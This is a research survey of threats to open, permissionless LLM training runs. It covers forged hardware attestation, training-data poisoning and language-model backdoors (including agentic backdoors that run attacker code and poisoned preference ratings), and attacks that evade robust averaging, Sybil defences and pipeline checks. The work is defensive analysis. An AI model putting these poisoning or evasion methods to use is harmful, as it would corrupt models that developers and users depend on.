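The damage depends on who is cheating. If an organiser admits only one contributor for each processor certificate, an attacker can use a stolen key to add only one false contributor rather than thousands. A free-rider must weigh the cost of the equipment and a suitable server against the earnings from one place in the run. At an assumed profit of 20 dollars a day, 1,000 dollars of equipment would pay for itself in 50 days, so the cost still deters free-riders from a long run, but only weakly. For a saboteur, the cost is trivial and one trusted place may be enough.

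### Repairs that depend on location

A software update won't solve this. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't use one to change the memory encryption of existing processors. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but it lists the same processor families in its notice about TEE.fail.

SGX on consumer processors had better encryption, which varied with every write to memory so that repeated data didn't look the same, but it could protect at most 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this feature when it moved SGX to servers, where it wanted to protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has since discontinued the consumer version, partly for performance reasons, and considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware.

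*PRA-TLS* (October 2026) addresses the narrower problem of catching a contributor who forwards an attestation request to somebody else's genuine machine. Two protected programs derive a key that they will share only if they are on the same computer. One sends the other a random number and gets it back encrypted. If it can't decrypt the reply, the report came from another computer. This would stop a simple relay, but it assumes that the shared key stays secret, and an interposer is designed to read secrets out of protected memory.

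Most other proposals try to establish where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency networks are adding checks that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or lists of processors known to be in safe places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to provide this assurance for confidential virtual machines, and *TEE Anchor* would add an endorsement from an organisation. Intel similarly suggests that data-centre owners could identify which processor certificates are theirs.

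These measures would probably stop contributors from attacking machines at home, because they would exclude home machines from the run. The cloud companies or the keeper of the list would vet contributors, so the run would in practice be whitelisted. That may be acceptable for a run whose contributors all rent their GPUs, but it rules out the idle gaming PCs that Diskin and colleagues wanted to use.

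### Attestation in use

Open training runs that rely on attestation are hard to find. The nearest working example is the network in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, which lets customers run programs on machines owned by strangers. Validators collect reports from these machines and send them to a service that uses Intel's and Nvidia's systems to verify them. They repeat the check while a machine is running. The network also requires all later reports from a virtual machine to come from the same internet address, which makes it harder to copy the encrypted disk and start it elsewhere. This rule might be awkward for home users whose addresses change.

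The design is careful, but it relies on TDX reports, and Chuang and colleagues showed that the owner of a TDX machine can forge them. They demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, including an interface to a language model. Dstack is a toolkit from the cryptocurrency project Phala for running programs under TDX. The network's repeated checks help against a provider who moves or alters a machine through software, but much less against one who has taken the signing key.

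Any run that used attestation would also depend heavily on a few companies. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) names AMD, Intel, Arm and Hygon as makers of suitable processor technology. The systems described here all depend on Nvidia for the GPU. Nvidia runs the servers used to check which certificates are still valid and which firmware measurements are correct, so it could shut out a contributor, or a whole generation of cards, by changing an entry on them. Most of its system is also closed, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from the outside. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chip, but they require far more computation.

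## Poisoned training data

A genuine GPU running the official program can still train on poisoned data, and how easily that happens depends on who chooses the data.

### Who chooses the data

The organiser may split a fixed public dataset into pieces called shards and give them to contributors. Poisoned data can get in before the organiser freezes the dataset, because much of the text comes from websites that strangers can edit. It can also get in later, if a contributor trains on something other than its shard.

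Other runs let contributors use private data, such as a company's documents. Each contributor picks or writes all of their own examples, and nobody else sees them. With crowdsourced data, people send in texts, label examples or rate a model's answers. The organiser can read all of this, but a false rating may look like an honest difference of opinion. Answers that contributors' machines generate for reinforcement learning are a related case.

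*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also interferes with the training procedure. A contributor who trains on their own machine can do both, while someone who only sends in texts or ratings is limited to data poisoning.

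Even a dataset that the organiser assembles alone is open to outsiders. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would get in through website comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies many training datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of these pages, they replaced the comments with poisoned text. About 71.9% of it survived when software extracted the plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality:

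$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker would have to try commenting on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, which is feasible with automation. The estimate is based on one filtering pipeline and was not tested on live websites. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that defences against bots could mean fewer pages are open to comments than estimated.

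### A nearly constant number of documents

The target of 250 poisoned documents comes from the largest published experiment on poisoned pre-training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

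The planted behaviour was a simple one: after a trigger phrase, the model should produce gibberish. Each poisoned document started as ordinary text, then contained the trigger and a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is

$$e^{L}$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They compared what each model wrote after 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

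The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. These documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. The table compares that total with what one of twenty equal contributors would supply.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Tokens from one contributor among twenty (5%) |
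|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 600 million |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 13 billion |

In the larger run, the contributor would supply about 31,000 times as many tokens as the attack needs, so it could train honestly on 99.99% of its data and still have more than enough left for the attack.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. It probably also matters that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more clean text does little to teach the model a different response to it.

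The researchers also ran a series of tests that needed less compute, resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved copy. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch raised the total number required, perhaps because the model has to train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps.

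One contributor to an open run could supply all 250 documents. In Covenant-72B, one contributor's round covered nearly 12 million tokens, so the documents would take up less than 4% of it. Putting them all in one round might not work, but a contributor usually stays for many rounds and could spread them out. Nobody in this literature has repeated the experiment with poison confined to one contributor's updates, so it is uncertain how well the figure of 250 applies to open runs.

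Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, gave a similar picture. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a curve to the success rate:

$$\text{success} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. By this curve, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, a backdoor that switched the language passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size.

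Souly and colleagues did not show that backdoors from pre-training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In their small test, corrective training almost eliminated the Pythia backdoor. But the corrective examples showed the model answering German questions in English, the opposite of the planted behaviour, and an organiser who doesn't know what behaviour was planted can't write such examples. The researchers also tested only simple behaviours and left open whether complicated ones need more poison.

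### Harder behaviours, and plain damage

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a company's name. Such a path could appear in a user's request without any help from the attacker. The figure was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters inside an unrelated task.

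They then reduced the amount of poison, using the rare string. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack's success rate fell to 1.4%. Those documents were short, and together they had about as many tokens as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. So the near-constant number holds for teaching a model to produce gibberish, but not for every backdoor. This doesn't make an open run much safer, because one contributor among twenty supplies 5% of the data, 50 times the 0.1% that worked well.

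A saboteur who only wants to make the model worse faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Here the share matters. If the organiser doubles the clean data and the amount of poison stays the same, $\varepsilon$ halves and the damage shrinks, whereas the gibberish backdoor would have remained.

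### Poisoned ratings and successive stages

Many assistants learn from human ratings. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The reward model then scores the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. An attacker who rates answers can put a trigger in the question and prefer the harmful answer whenever the trigger appears. The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, which trains the assistant to give them.

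Rando and Tramèr established this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024). Later work covers newer training methods and combinations of attacks. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) found direct preference optimisation (DPO) more vulnerable than the older method, PPO, according to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026). DPO trains the assistant directly on the rated pairs, while PPO uses a reward model.

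A June 2026 study by Sanderson and colleagues tracks poisoned data through successive stages of training. They first fine-tuned four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on written examples that included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. Subsequent DPO or PPO training on clean data reduced its success rate to almost zero.

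The backdoor was weakened but still present. On the smallest model, the attack's success rate after DPO was 0% when only refusals were poisoned (up to 4% of them), 92.8% when only rated pairs were poisoned (1.5%), and 100% when both were poisoned (0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs). With PPO, poisoning 5% of the ratings achieved almost nothing alone, but in the larger models it revived a backdoor planted in the first stage. An organiser who tests each stage separately could therefore wrongly conclude that both are safe.

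The percentages in these results refer to two different datasets, so equal totals do not mean equal numbers of examples. The strong combinations also used the same trigger at both stages, which implies one attacker or a coordinated group. When Sanderson and colleagues gave two independent attackers different triggers, the later attacker dominated. In an open run, though, one person could easily write examples under one name and rate answers under another.

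### Hashes and assigned shards

An organiser who distributes a public dataset can publish a hash of every shard. Contributors compare each published hash with the hash of the file they downloaded. This detects files altered during distribution but, like attestation, does not detect poison that was in the data before it was approved.

Nor does the hash bind the contributor. An update is the result of a calculation

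$$\Delta = F(\theta, D)$$

on the current parameters $\theta$ and whatever data $D$ the contributor's program reads. The published hash plays no part in $F$. A contributor can download the right shard, confirm the hash, and then give the program a different file or add some documents of its own. A signed statement that it used the shard is only a promise.

Assigning the data gives a little more protection. If a public rule determines which examples each contributor must use in each round, contributors can't choose the ones that suit them. A validator can also test whether an update fits the assigned examples better than others, and some networks use this test when calculating payments. The test catches a contributor who ignored the assignment, but it is much less likely to catch one who replaced 4% of the data, because the update still reflects the other 96%. To detect a small swap, somebody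 has to repeat the calculation with the assigned data, or the contributor's hardware has to provide proof of which program it ran that its owner can't forge.

### Filters and records of origin

An organiser who crowdsources texts can at least inspect them. Deduplication removes repeated documents, and quality filters remove junk. Both probably work well against a lazy attacker, because 250 pages of gibberish should stand out. Graf and colleagues also tried having a language model rewrite the text before training, as some developers already do. This removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted.

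Hu and colleagues found that deduplication made no difference to how many poisoned comments got through. They had a language model write the poisoned text on thousands of topics in dozens of styles, so there was little repetition. Their most effective documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, for example as a note about a software repair.

A filter also has to be nearly perfect. If it catches a fraction $q$ of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through submits

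$$\frac{250}{1-q}$$

At 99%, that means 25,000 documents. If they were as long as the ones Souly and colleagues used, they would make up about 0.3% of the data from one of twenty contributors to the 13-billion-parameter run.

Some poisoned data contains nothing for a filter to find. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user named Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German, but a copy fine-tuned on these and 100,000 clean lists for other users answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

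Their explanation is that a model trained only on the poisoned lists can't learn whether German goes with the name Michael or with the task of continuing numbers. The clean lists have the same task without the name, so adding them teaches the model to connect German with Michael. The number experiment depends on the two models starting from the same parameters, but Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with old and modern bird names, where no model had written the poison. An organiser who tests each contributor's data by training a small model on it could therefore approve data that becomes harmful only after mixing.

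Records of origin show where each document came from, which helps an organiser decide whom to trust and, after an attack, which documents to remove. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, and comparing copies of a page saved at different times to spot new user-written text. Removing a poisoned document doesn't remove what the model learned from it, so the organiser has to go back to a copy of the model saved before the poisoning and retrain from there. In a permissionless run, the record may lead only to a cryptographic key that the attacker has already abandoned.

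### Private data

A contributor with private data can commit to one version of it by publishing a hash before training. The organiser could ask to see a random sample, but a sample is a poor way to find rare documents. One contributor's share of the 13-billion-parameter run would come to about 7.7 million documents of the length above. If 250 contained poison, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them with probability

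$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{7{,}700{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 3\%$$

Even if a sample of the contributor's data included poisoned examples, somebody would still have to recognise them. The contributor could also commit to a clean dataset and train on another, as with a public shard. A contributor that joined because it can't legally or commercially show its data to others can't share even a sample. The organiser then has only the updates to examine, using averaging rules designed to detect unusual ones.

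### Searching for a trigger after training

Souly and colleagues survey earlier defences, including several ways to look for a backdoor in a finished model. Some flag unusual words in the input, which causes false alarms because real text has many of them too. Others search for inputs that set off suspicious behaviour, or compare the model's internal patterns with those of clean models. Other defences try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger, by pruning suspicious parts of the network or training it further on clean examples.

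All of these are harder when the trigger is ordinary text, such as a file path with a company's name in it, which no one would find unusual. Standard tests of ability don't help either. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pre-training and the clean one 58.3%. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, since the attack has to end in a command whatever the trigger was. That protects users who run the agent behind such checks, but it doesn't stop a model from giving bad advice in plain text.

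## Poisoned updates and robust averaging

An organiser who can't see a contributor's data still receives its updates, and can combine them in a way that limits the effect of any single one. A plain average sets no such limit. Suppose five contributors propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20 to one parameter. The mean is

$$\frac{1.0+1.1+0.9+1.0-20}{5} = -3.2$$

so the parameter moves the wrong way although four of the five agree. An attacker who knows the other four numbers can produce any average $a$ by sending $5a-4$. Fixed weights don't help either. Long cites a 2017 result by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear way of combining updates withstands even one contributor who may send anything.

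### Four replacements for the mean

The median takes the middle value separately for each parameter. If $x_{i,j}$ is the change that contributor $i$ proposes to parameter $j$, the result is

$$\text{median}(x_{1,j},\ldots,x_{n,j})$$

which is 1.0 for the five updates above. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{k=b+1}^{n-b} x_{(k),j}$$

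Here $x_{(k),j}$ is the $k$-th smallest value. With $b=1$ it drops −20 and 1.1 and gives about 0.97.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and keeps only one. The organiser guesses the number of attackers, $q$, and adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-q-2$ nearest neighbours, $N_i$. Krum returns the update with the lowest total:

$$x_k, \quad k=\arg\min_i \sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

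With $q=1$, each update in the example has two neighbours. Both updates of 1.0 score 0.01 and the update of −20 scores about 878, so Krum returns 1.0.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping. It starts from a guess $v$, usually the result of the previous round, and limits how far each update can pull away from it:

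$$v_{\text{new}} = v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

With $v=1.0$ and a limit $\tau$ of 0.5, the deviation of −21 shrinks to −0.5. The five deviations now average −0.1, so the result is 0.9. One update can move the result by at most $\tau/n$, or 0.1, in a single pass.

| Rule | Result for the five updates | Attackers tolerated among 25 contributors | Work per round |
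|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0 | 12 | Grows roughly with the number of contributors |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 12 | Grows roughly with the number of contributors |
| Krum | 1.0 | 11 | Grows with the square of the number: 300 comparisons of whole updates |
| Centred clipping | 0.9 | 2 by proof, more in experiments | Grows with the number of contributors |

The proof for centred clipping applies when attackers make up at most 10% of the group. It bounds the error at 4,000 times the attackers' share times the variance among honest updates, a loose bound that Karimireddy and colleagues say they didn't try to tighten.

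For a large model, moving the updates can be more of a bottleneck than the arithmetic. With ten billion parameters, a central server would have to collect 500 gigabytes of uncompressed updates from 25 contributors before it could compute a median. The median and the trimmed mean are computed separately for each parameter, so several machines can divide the work.

Compression causes a different problem, because contributors to a run like Covenant-72B leave most values out of their updates. If the organiser counts the missing values as zero, the median for a parameter is zero unless about half the contributors send a value for it, so a plain median would probably discard most of the training.

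### Attacks that look ordinary

Attackers can hide in the normal spread among honest updates. If two of the five contributors in the earlier example are attackers who both send 0.9, the lowest honest value, the updates are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. No single value looks suspicious, but the median is 0.9 and the mean is 0.96, so the median is further than the mean from the honest average of 1.0.

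Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, did this to every parameter of a model at once, round after round. Their attackers didn't need to see other contributors' updates, because they could estimate the honest spread from their own work. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, their model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When a fifth of the contributors shifted each parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 28% of its value under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum. Krum did worst because it copies a single contributor's update, which was often a malicious one. Its accuracy fell by a third even when only 5% of contributors were attackers.

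Twelve attackers among 51 contributors used the same method to plant a backdoor, teaching the model to assign one class to any image with a bright patch in the corner. The backdoor worked on 80.7% of such images under the trimmed mean and 95.1% under Krum, but only 7.3% under plain averaging. Plain averaging also failed when Baruch and colleagues used larger shifts on a simpler task, recognising handwritten digits. The backdoor then worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed.

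Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, found a gap in the guarantees themselves. A typical guarantee limits the distance between the combined update and the honest average. But training makes progress only if the combined update $A$ points broadly the same way as the true gradient $g$, which means that their inner product must not be negative:

$$\langle g, A\rangle \ge 0$$

Late in training, the gradient $g$ is close to zero, but gradients from different batches still vary. An update can then be very close to $g$ and still point the opposite way. In one example using the median, three honest contributors send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, so the median of all five updates is −0.1.

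Krum would reject −4 and −2, but it is vulnerable to small reversed updates. If attackers all send the same update, their copies are at zero distance from each other, so their scores are low. In another of Xie and colleagues' examples, Krum chooses −0.1, sent three times, over six honest updates between 0 and 0.5. They also attacked an image model with 25 contributors, and training failed under the median with 12 attackers and under Krum with 11. These were worst cases, with the highest numbers of attackers in the table. They still show that a defence can pass a test against one size of reversed update and fail against another. Krum had passed an earlier test because the attackers had made their reversed updates very large.

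### Backdoors in a single update

Much of the work on backdoors comes from federated learning, in which a shared model learns from private data that stays on people's devices. A phone maker, for example, can train a model that suggests the next word without collecting what people type. Each device trains its copy of the model alone for a while and sends back the total change to it, much as contributors do in recent open runs.

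Averaging normally dilutes an attacker's change. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, cancelled the dilution by enlarging the malicious update. Suppose the organiser averages ten updates and the nine honest ones roughly cancel out, as they do near the end of training. If the attacker has its own version $X$ of the shared model $\theta$ and sends ten times the difference, the new shared model is

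$$\theta+\frac{1}{10}\times 10\,(X-\theta)=X$$

This attack is called model replacement. In one experiment with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round, a single attacker took part in one round. The backdoor made an image model classify, for instance, green cars as birds. It worked almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards and then gradually faded, while accuracy on other images stayed the same. Poisoned data alone had no effect in one round.

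Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained a word predictor on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users. An attacker controlling eight of those users could make the model complete a chosen sentence with the attacker's word half the time. They say in their introduction that data poisoning needed 400 users to do the same, but their results section gives 2.5% of users, or about 2,000. By either count, an attacker who can edit the update needs far fewer users than one who can edit only the data.

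The 2026 paper *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* describes model replacement as less realistic in practice and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as training continues. Both points are weaker in an open run, because a contributor can usually submit an update every round and renew the backdoor, whereas a phone in federated learning may be selected only once in months.

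Clipping stops the crude version, as does rescaling every update to the same size, which some live runs do. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) therefore kept their malicious updates within the size limit and chose backdoors that honest training would rarely overwrite. Their triggers were ordinary but rare inputs. For example, the model learned to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. They report success against clipping, added noise and Krum with only 0.5% to 1% of participants malicious, but don't claim that every possible defence would fail.

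The rules in the table keep training from going off course, but these results show that they are poorly suited to stopping a patient saboteur, because a model with a backdoor can still train well. An attacker may need a large share of the updates to ruin the model, but only one in a hundred to plant a backdoor that affects rare inputs.

### Why memory helps

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all treat each round as if it were the first. An attacker who shifts every update slightly in the same direction looks like an honest contributor with an unlucky batch, and nobody checks whether the same contributor was unlucky last time. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this is a basic limitation. For any rule without memory, there are simple training problems on which the error never falls below the order of

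$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training lasts. Here $\delta$ is the attackers' share, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

Their remedy is momentum, a running average of a contributor's gradients:

$$m_t=(1-\beta)\,g_t+\beta\,m_{t-1}$$

Each contributor sends a running average $m_t$ instead of its latest gradient $g_t$. When $\beta$ is close to 1, the average covers many past rounds. Averaging shrinks the random noise in honest gradients but does not shrink a deliberate shift repeated every round. Suppose an attacker shifts its gradient by half a standard deviation each round, which is too little to notice in any single round. In a simple average over 100 rounds, the honest spread falls to a tenth of a standard deviation, so the attacker's shift is five times the honest spread.

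Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 contributors. Five were attackers in most tests, and eleven were attackers in the test of Xie and colleagues' attack. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all cases.

Their theory also shows that recruiting more people has limited value. The remaining error after $T$ rounds is roughly proportional to

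$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

Without attackers, increasing the number of contributors from 100 to 200 halves the term in brackets. With 10% attackers, the term falls only from 0.11 to 0.105. The analysis covers attacks on the training process as a whole, and Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors as an open challenge.

### Doing without a trusted server

Most of these rules assume that an honest server does the averaging. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, removed the server by combining centred clipping with random checks and bans. Every participant has the whole dataset, and a public random number determines which examples each must use. One step works as follows:

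1. Each participant computes its gradient, cuts it into as many pieces as there are participants, and publishes a hash of every piece. It then sends each piece to a different participant.
2. Each participant combines the pieces it has received by centred clipping. It publishes a hash of the result before sending it out.
3. The group generates a random number together, in such a way that no member can predict or control it.
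4. The participants use this number to test the averaging. If $v$ is the correct result of repeated clipping, the clipped deviations from it add up to zero. Each participant measures its own deviation along a random direction and publishes a single number, and these numbers must also add up to zero.
5. The random number also selects a few validators. Each recomputes another participant's gradient instead of doing its own training work. If the hashes differ, the validator makes an accusation and everybody repeats the calculation. The group bans the cheat or, if the accusation was false, the accuser.

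The test in the fourth step catches a machine that returns a false average, without anyone having to collect all the gradients again. The extra traffic depends on the number of participants but not on the size of the model. Clipping limits the damage an attacker can do in one step, and an attacker who keeps going will probably be caught by the random checks and removed from the training run.

The main image experiment had 16 participants, seven of whom attacked from step 1,000. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough against every attack except the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues, which required two validators, or an eighth of the group's computing power. The group usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps, and the model recovered its accuracy. With no attack, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by only 0.6%. Strong clipping left the model more exposed to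 small shifts, while weak clipping left it more exposed to large ones.

Gorbunov and colleagues then trained ALBERT-large, a small language model by present standards, with seven attackers among 16 machines and later with 31 among 64. In the larger test, the group banned all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps, and training caught up with its normal course after about 150. This result is impressive with nearly half the machines malicious, but they tried only two attacks at this scale and ran each once. They left the attacks of Baruch and Xie out of the language-model tests because the attackers would have had to exchange extra data at every step, which a determined attacker might manage.

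None of the experiments tried to plant a backdoor. Recomputing a gradient would expose a backdoor added to the update if a validator checked that update, but it would miss a backdoor that came from the shared dataset, because the validator would train on the same poisoned data. Comparing hashes also requires two machines to produce the same gradient to the last bit. All 16 machines in the first language-model test had the same type of GPU, but volunteers would have different types, which would round differently. According to Long, methods of this kind don't extend to runs that split one model among several machines.

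### Language models and long rounds

Much of the recent research on language models deals with federated fine-tuning. *FedGraph* (2026) defends against backdoors by changing how the server combines updates, and *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses poisoned examples scattered among the participants' data. Fine-tuning is easier to defend than an open run that trains a model from nothing, because it is short and the organiser has a finished model to compare the result with.

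Many open runs that train from scratch use methods related to DiLoCo, which trains with pseudo-gradients. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea back to federated learning, so the attacks of Bagdasaryan and Wang were designed for training rounds much like these. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues' larger model had ten million parameters, and Covenant-72B has over 7,000 times as many, so it is unclear how well their results carry over.

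Long rounds probably help the defender because a pseudo-gradient sums many batches, so some of the noise in honest updates cancels out before they are sent, as it does with momentum. But the copies of the model also drift further apart with more local steps, which widens the spread of honest updates in which an attacker can hide. *Bant* (2025) extends a Byzantine-robust method to several local steps, but convergence gets worse as the round gets longer.

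DiLoCo already uses momentum, but usually applies it after averaging the contributors' updates, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the method. Karimireddy and colleagues' defence needs momentum before averaging. Momentum applied afterwards can't reveal which contributor is always off in the same direction, because the average no longer separates their updates. It also carries part of a bad update into later rounds.

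The random checks of Gorbunov and colleagues also require more computation, because a validator has to redo the whole round, and small rounding differences can grow over more steps.

### Free identities and unusual data

Every limit in the table is a share of contributors counted by name, so none of them holds against a Sybil attack, in which one attacker joins under many names. Remembering contributors' past updates doesn't help against somebody who appears under a new name each round. Karimireddy and colleagues assume in their proof that the same contributors are malicious throughout. They suggest registering everyone in advance, perhaps with identification, but the run would then no longer be permissionless.

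Gorbunov and colleagues propose a probation period instead. A newcomer computes gradients that the group checks but doesn't use, and it earns trust only after $T$ of them have passed. Suppose an attacker with one GPU splits its time between two names, working honestly for the first in a share $p$ of the steps. The expected number of names that become trusted is

$$p^T+(1-p)^T$$

With an even split and $T=10$, that is about 0.002, compared with 1 if the GPU works for only one name. Influence then depends on computing power, as it does in Gonka. Gorbunov and colleagues call the scheme a heuristic and don't offer a proof. It requires attackers to have less than half of the total computing power, and a banned attacker can return by serving another probation. That limit is too high to prevent a backdoor that needs only one contributor in a hundred.

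Robust averaging can also suppress honest updates from contributors with unusual data, because it doesn't distinguish them from an attacker's. Suppose four people train on English text and one on Bengali. For a parameter that matters only in Bengali, their updates might be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The median and the trimmed mean are both 0, and Krum returns one of the English updates. Centred clipping around 0 with a limit of 0.5 gives 0.1, while the plain mean gives 1.

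This can happen even when everyone draws from the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on 16 machines with no attackers, using a dataset in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. With the median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common digits and never exceeded 75% accuracy. Trimmed mean and centred clipping avoided this problem. The result matters for language models too, because much of what a model should learn appears in only a few documents.

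*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that DiLoCo-style methods have the advantage of working well when contributors' datasets differ. But these differences also make defence harder, because when honest updates vary more, an attacker can alter an update further without it standing out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues make this point about federated learning, which is meant to learn from unusual data and therefore has to accept unusual updates. Wang and colleagues found that filtering out suspected attackers also removed honest users whose data was merely diverse.

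An organiser can reduce the problem by assigning everyone random parts of one public dataset, but then the training can't use private data. Long mentions a method by Farhadkhani and colleagues that doesn't require every participant to have the whole dataset, but its guarantee holds only if attackers are at most one in eleven of the group (9.09%).

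## Attacks by a contributor who holds part of the model

Robust averaging, such as taking the median of five updates, needs several contributors to compute updates for the same parameters. In a pipeline, contributors hold different layers, and a small run may have only one machine for each slice of the model, leaving no second version of that machine's output to compare.

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public pipeline runs between September 2025 and September 2026, for models with 7.5, 8 and 13 billion parameters. According to Pluralis, more than 1,700 consumer GPUs took part in the first run.

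### Nothing to compare

A contributor in the middle of a pipeline sees neither the training text nor the model's answers, so it can't insert poisoned documents. But it can return any activations and gradients it chooses. The next machine can't work out what the numbers should have been, because it doesn't have the earlier layers.

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out two further difficulties in *Position*. Activations vary more with the text than gradients do, so unusual activations may only reflect unusual text. A pipeline also has many more exchanges to check. With six slices, each batch involves five transfers forward and five back, and an attacker could tamper with any of them.

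Larger runs assign several machines to each slice. These machines hold the same layers but process different text, so the organiser can't check their activations by voting. They do average their parameter updates, and robust averaging rules can apply there.

### Flipped signs and noise

Lu and colleagues also carried out the first attack on this kind of training, a deliberately crude one. In the forward version, the attacker reverses the sign of every activation before passing it on. In the backward version, the attacker sends random noise instead of gradients. The attacker controls one slice at a time, but never the first or last, which belong to the organiser.

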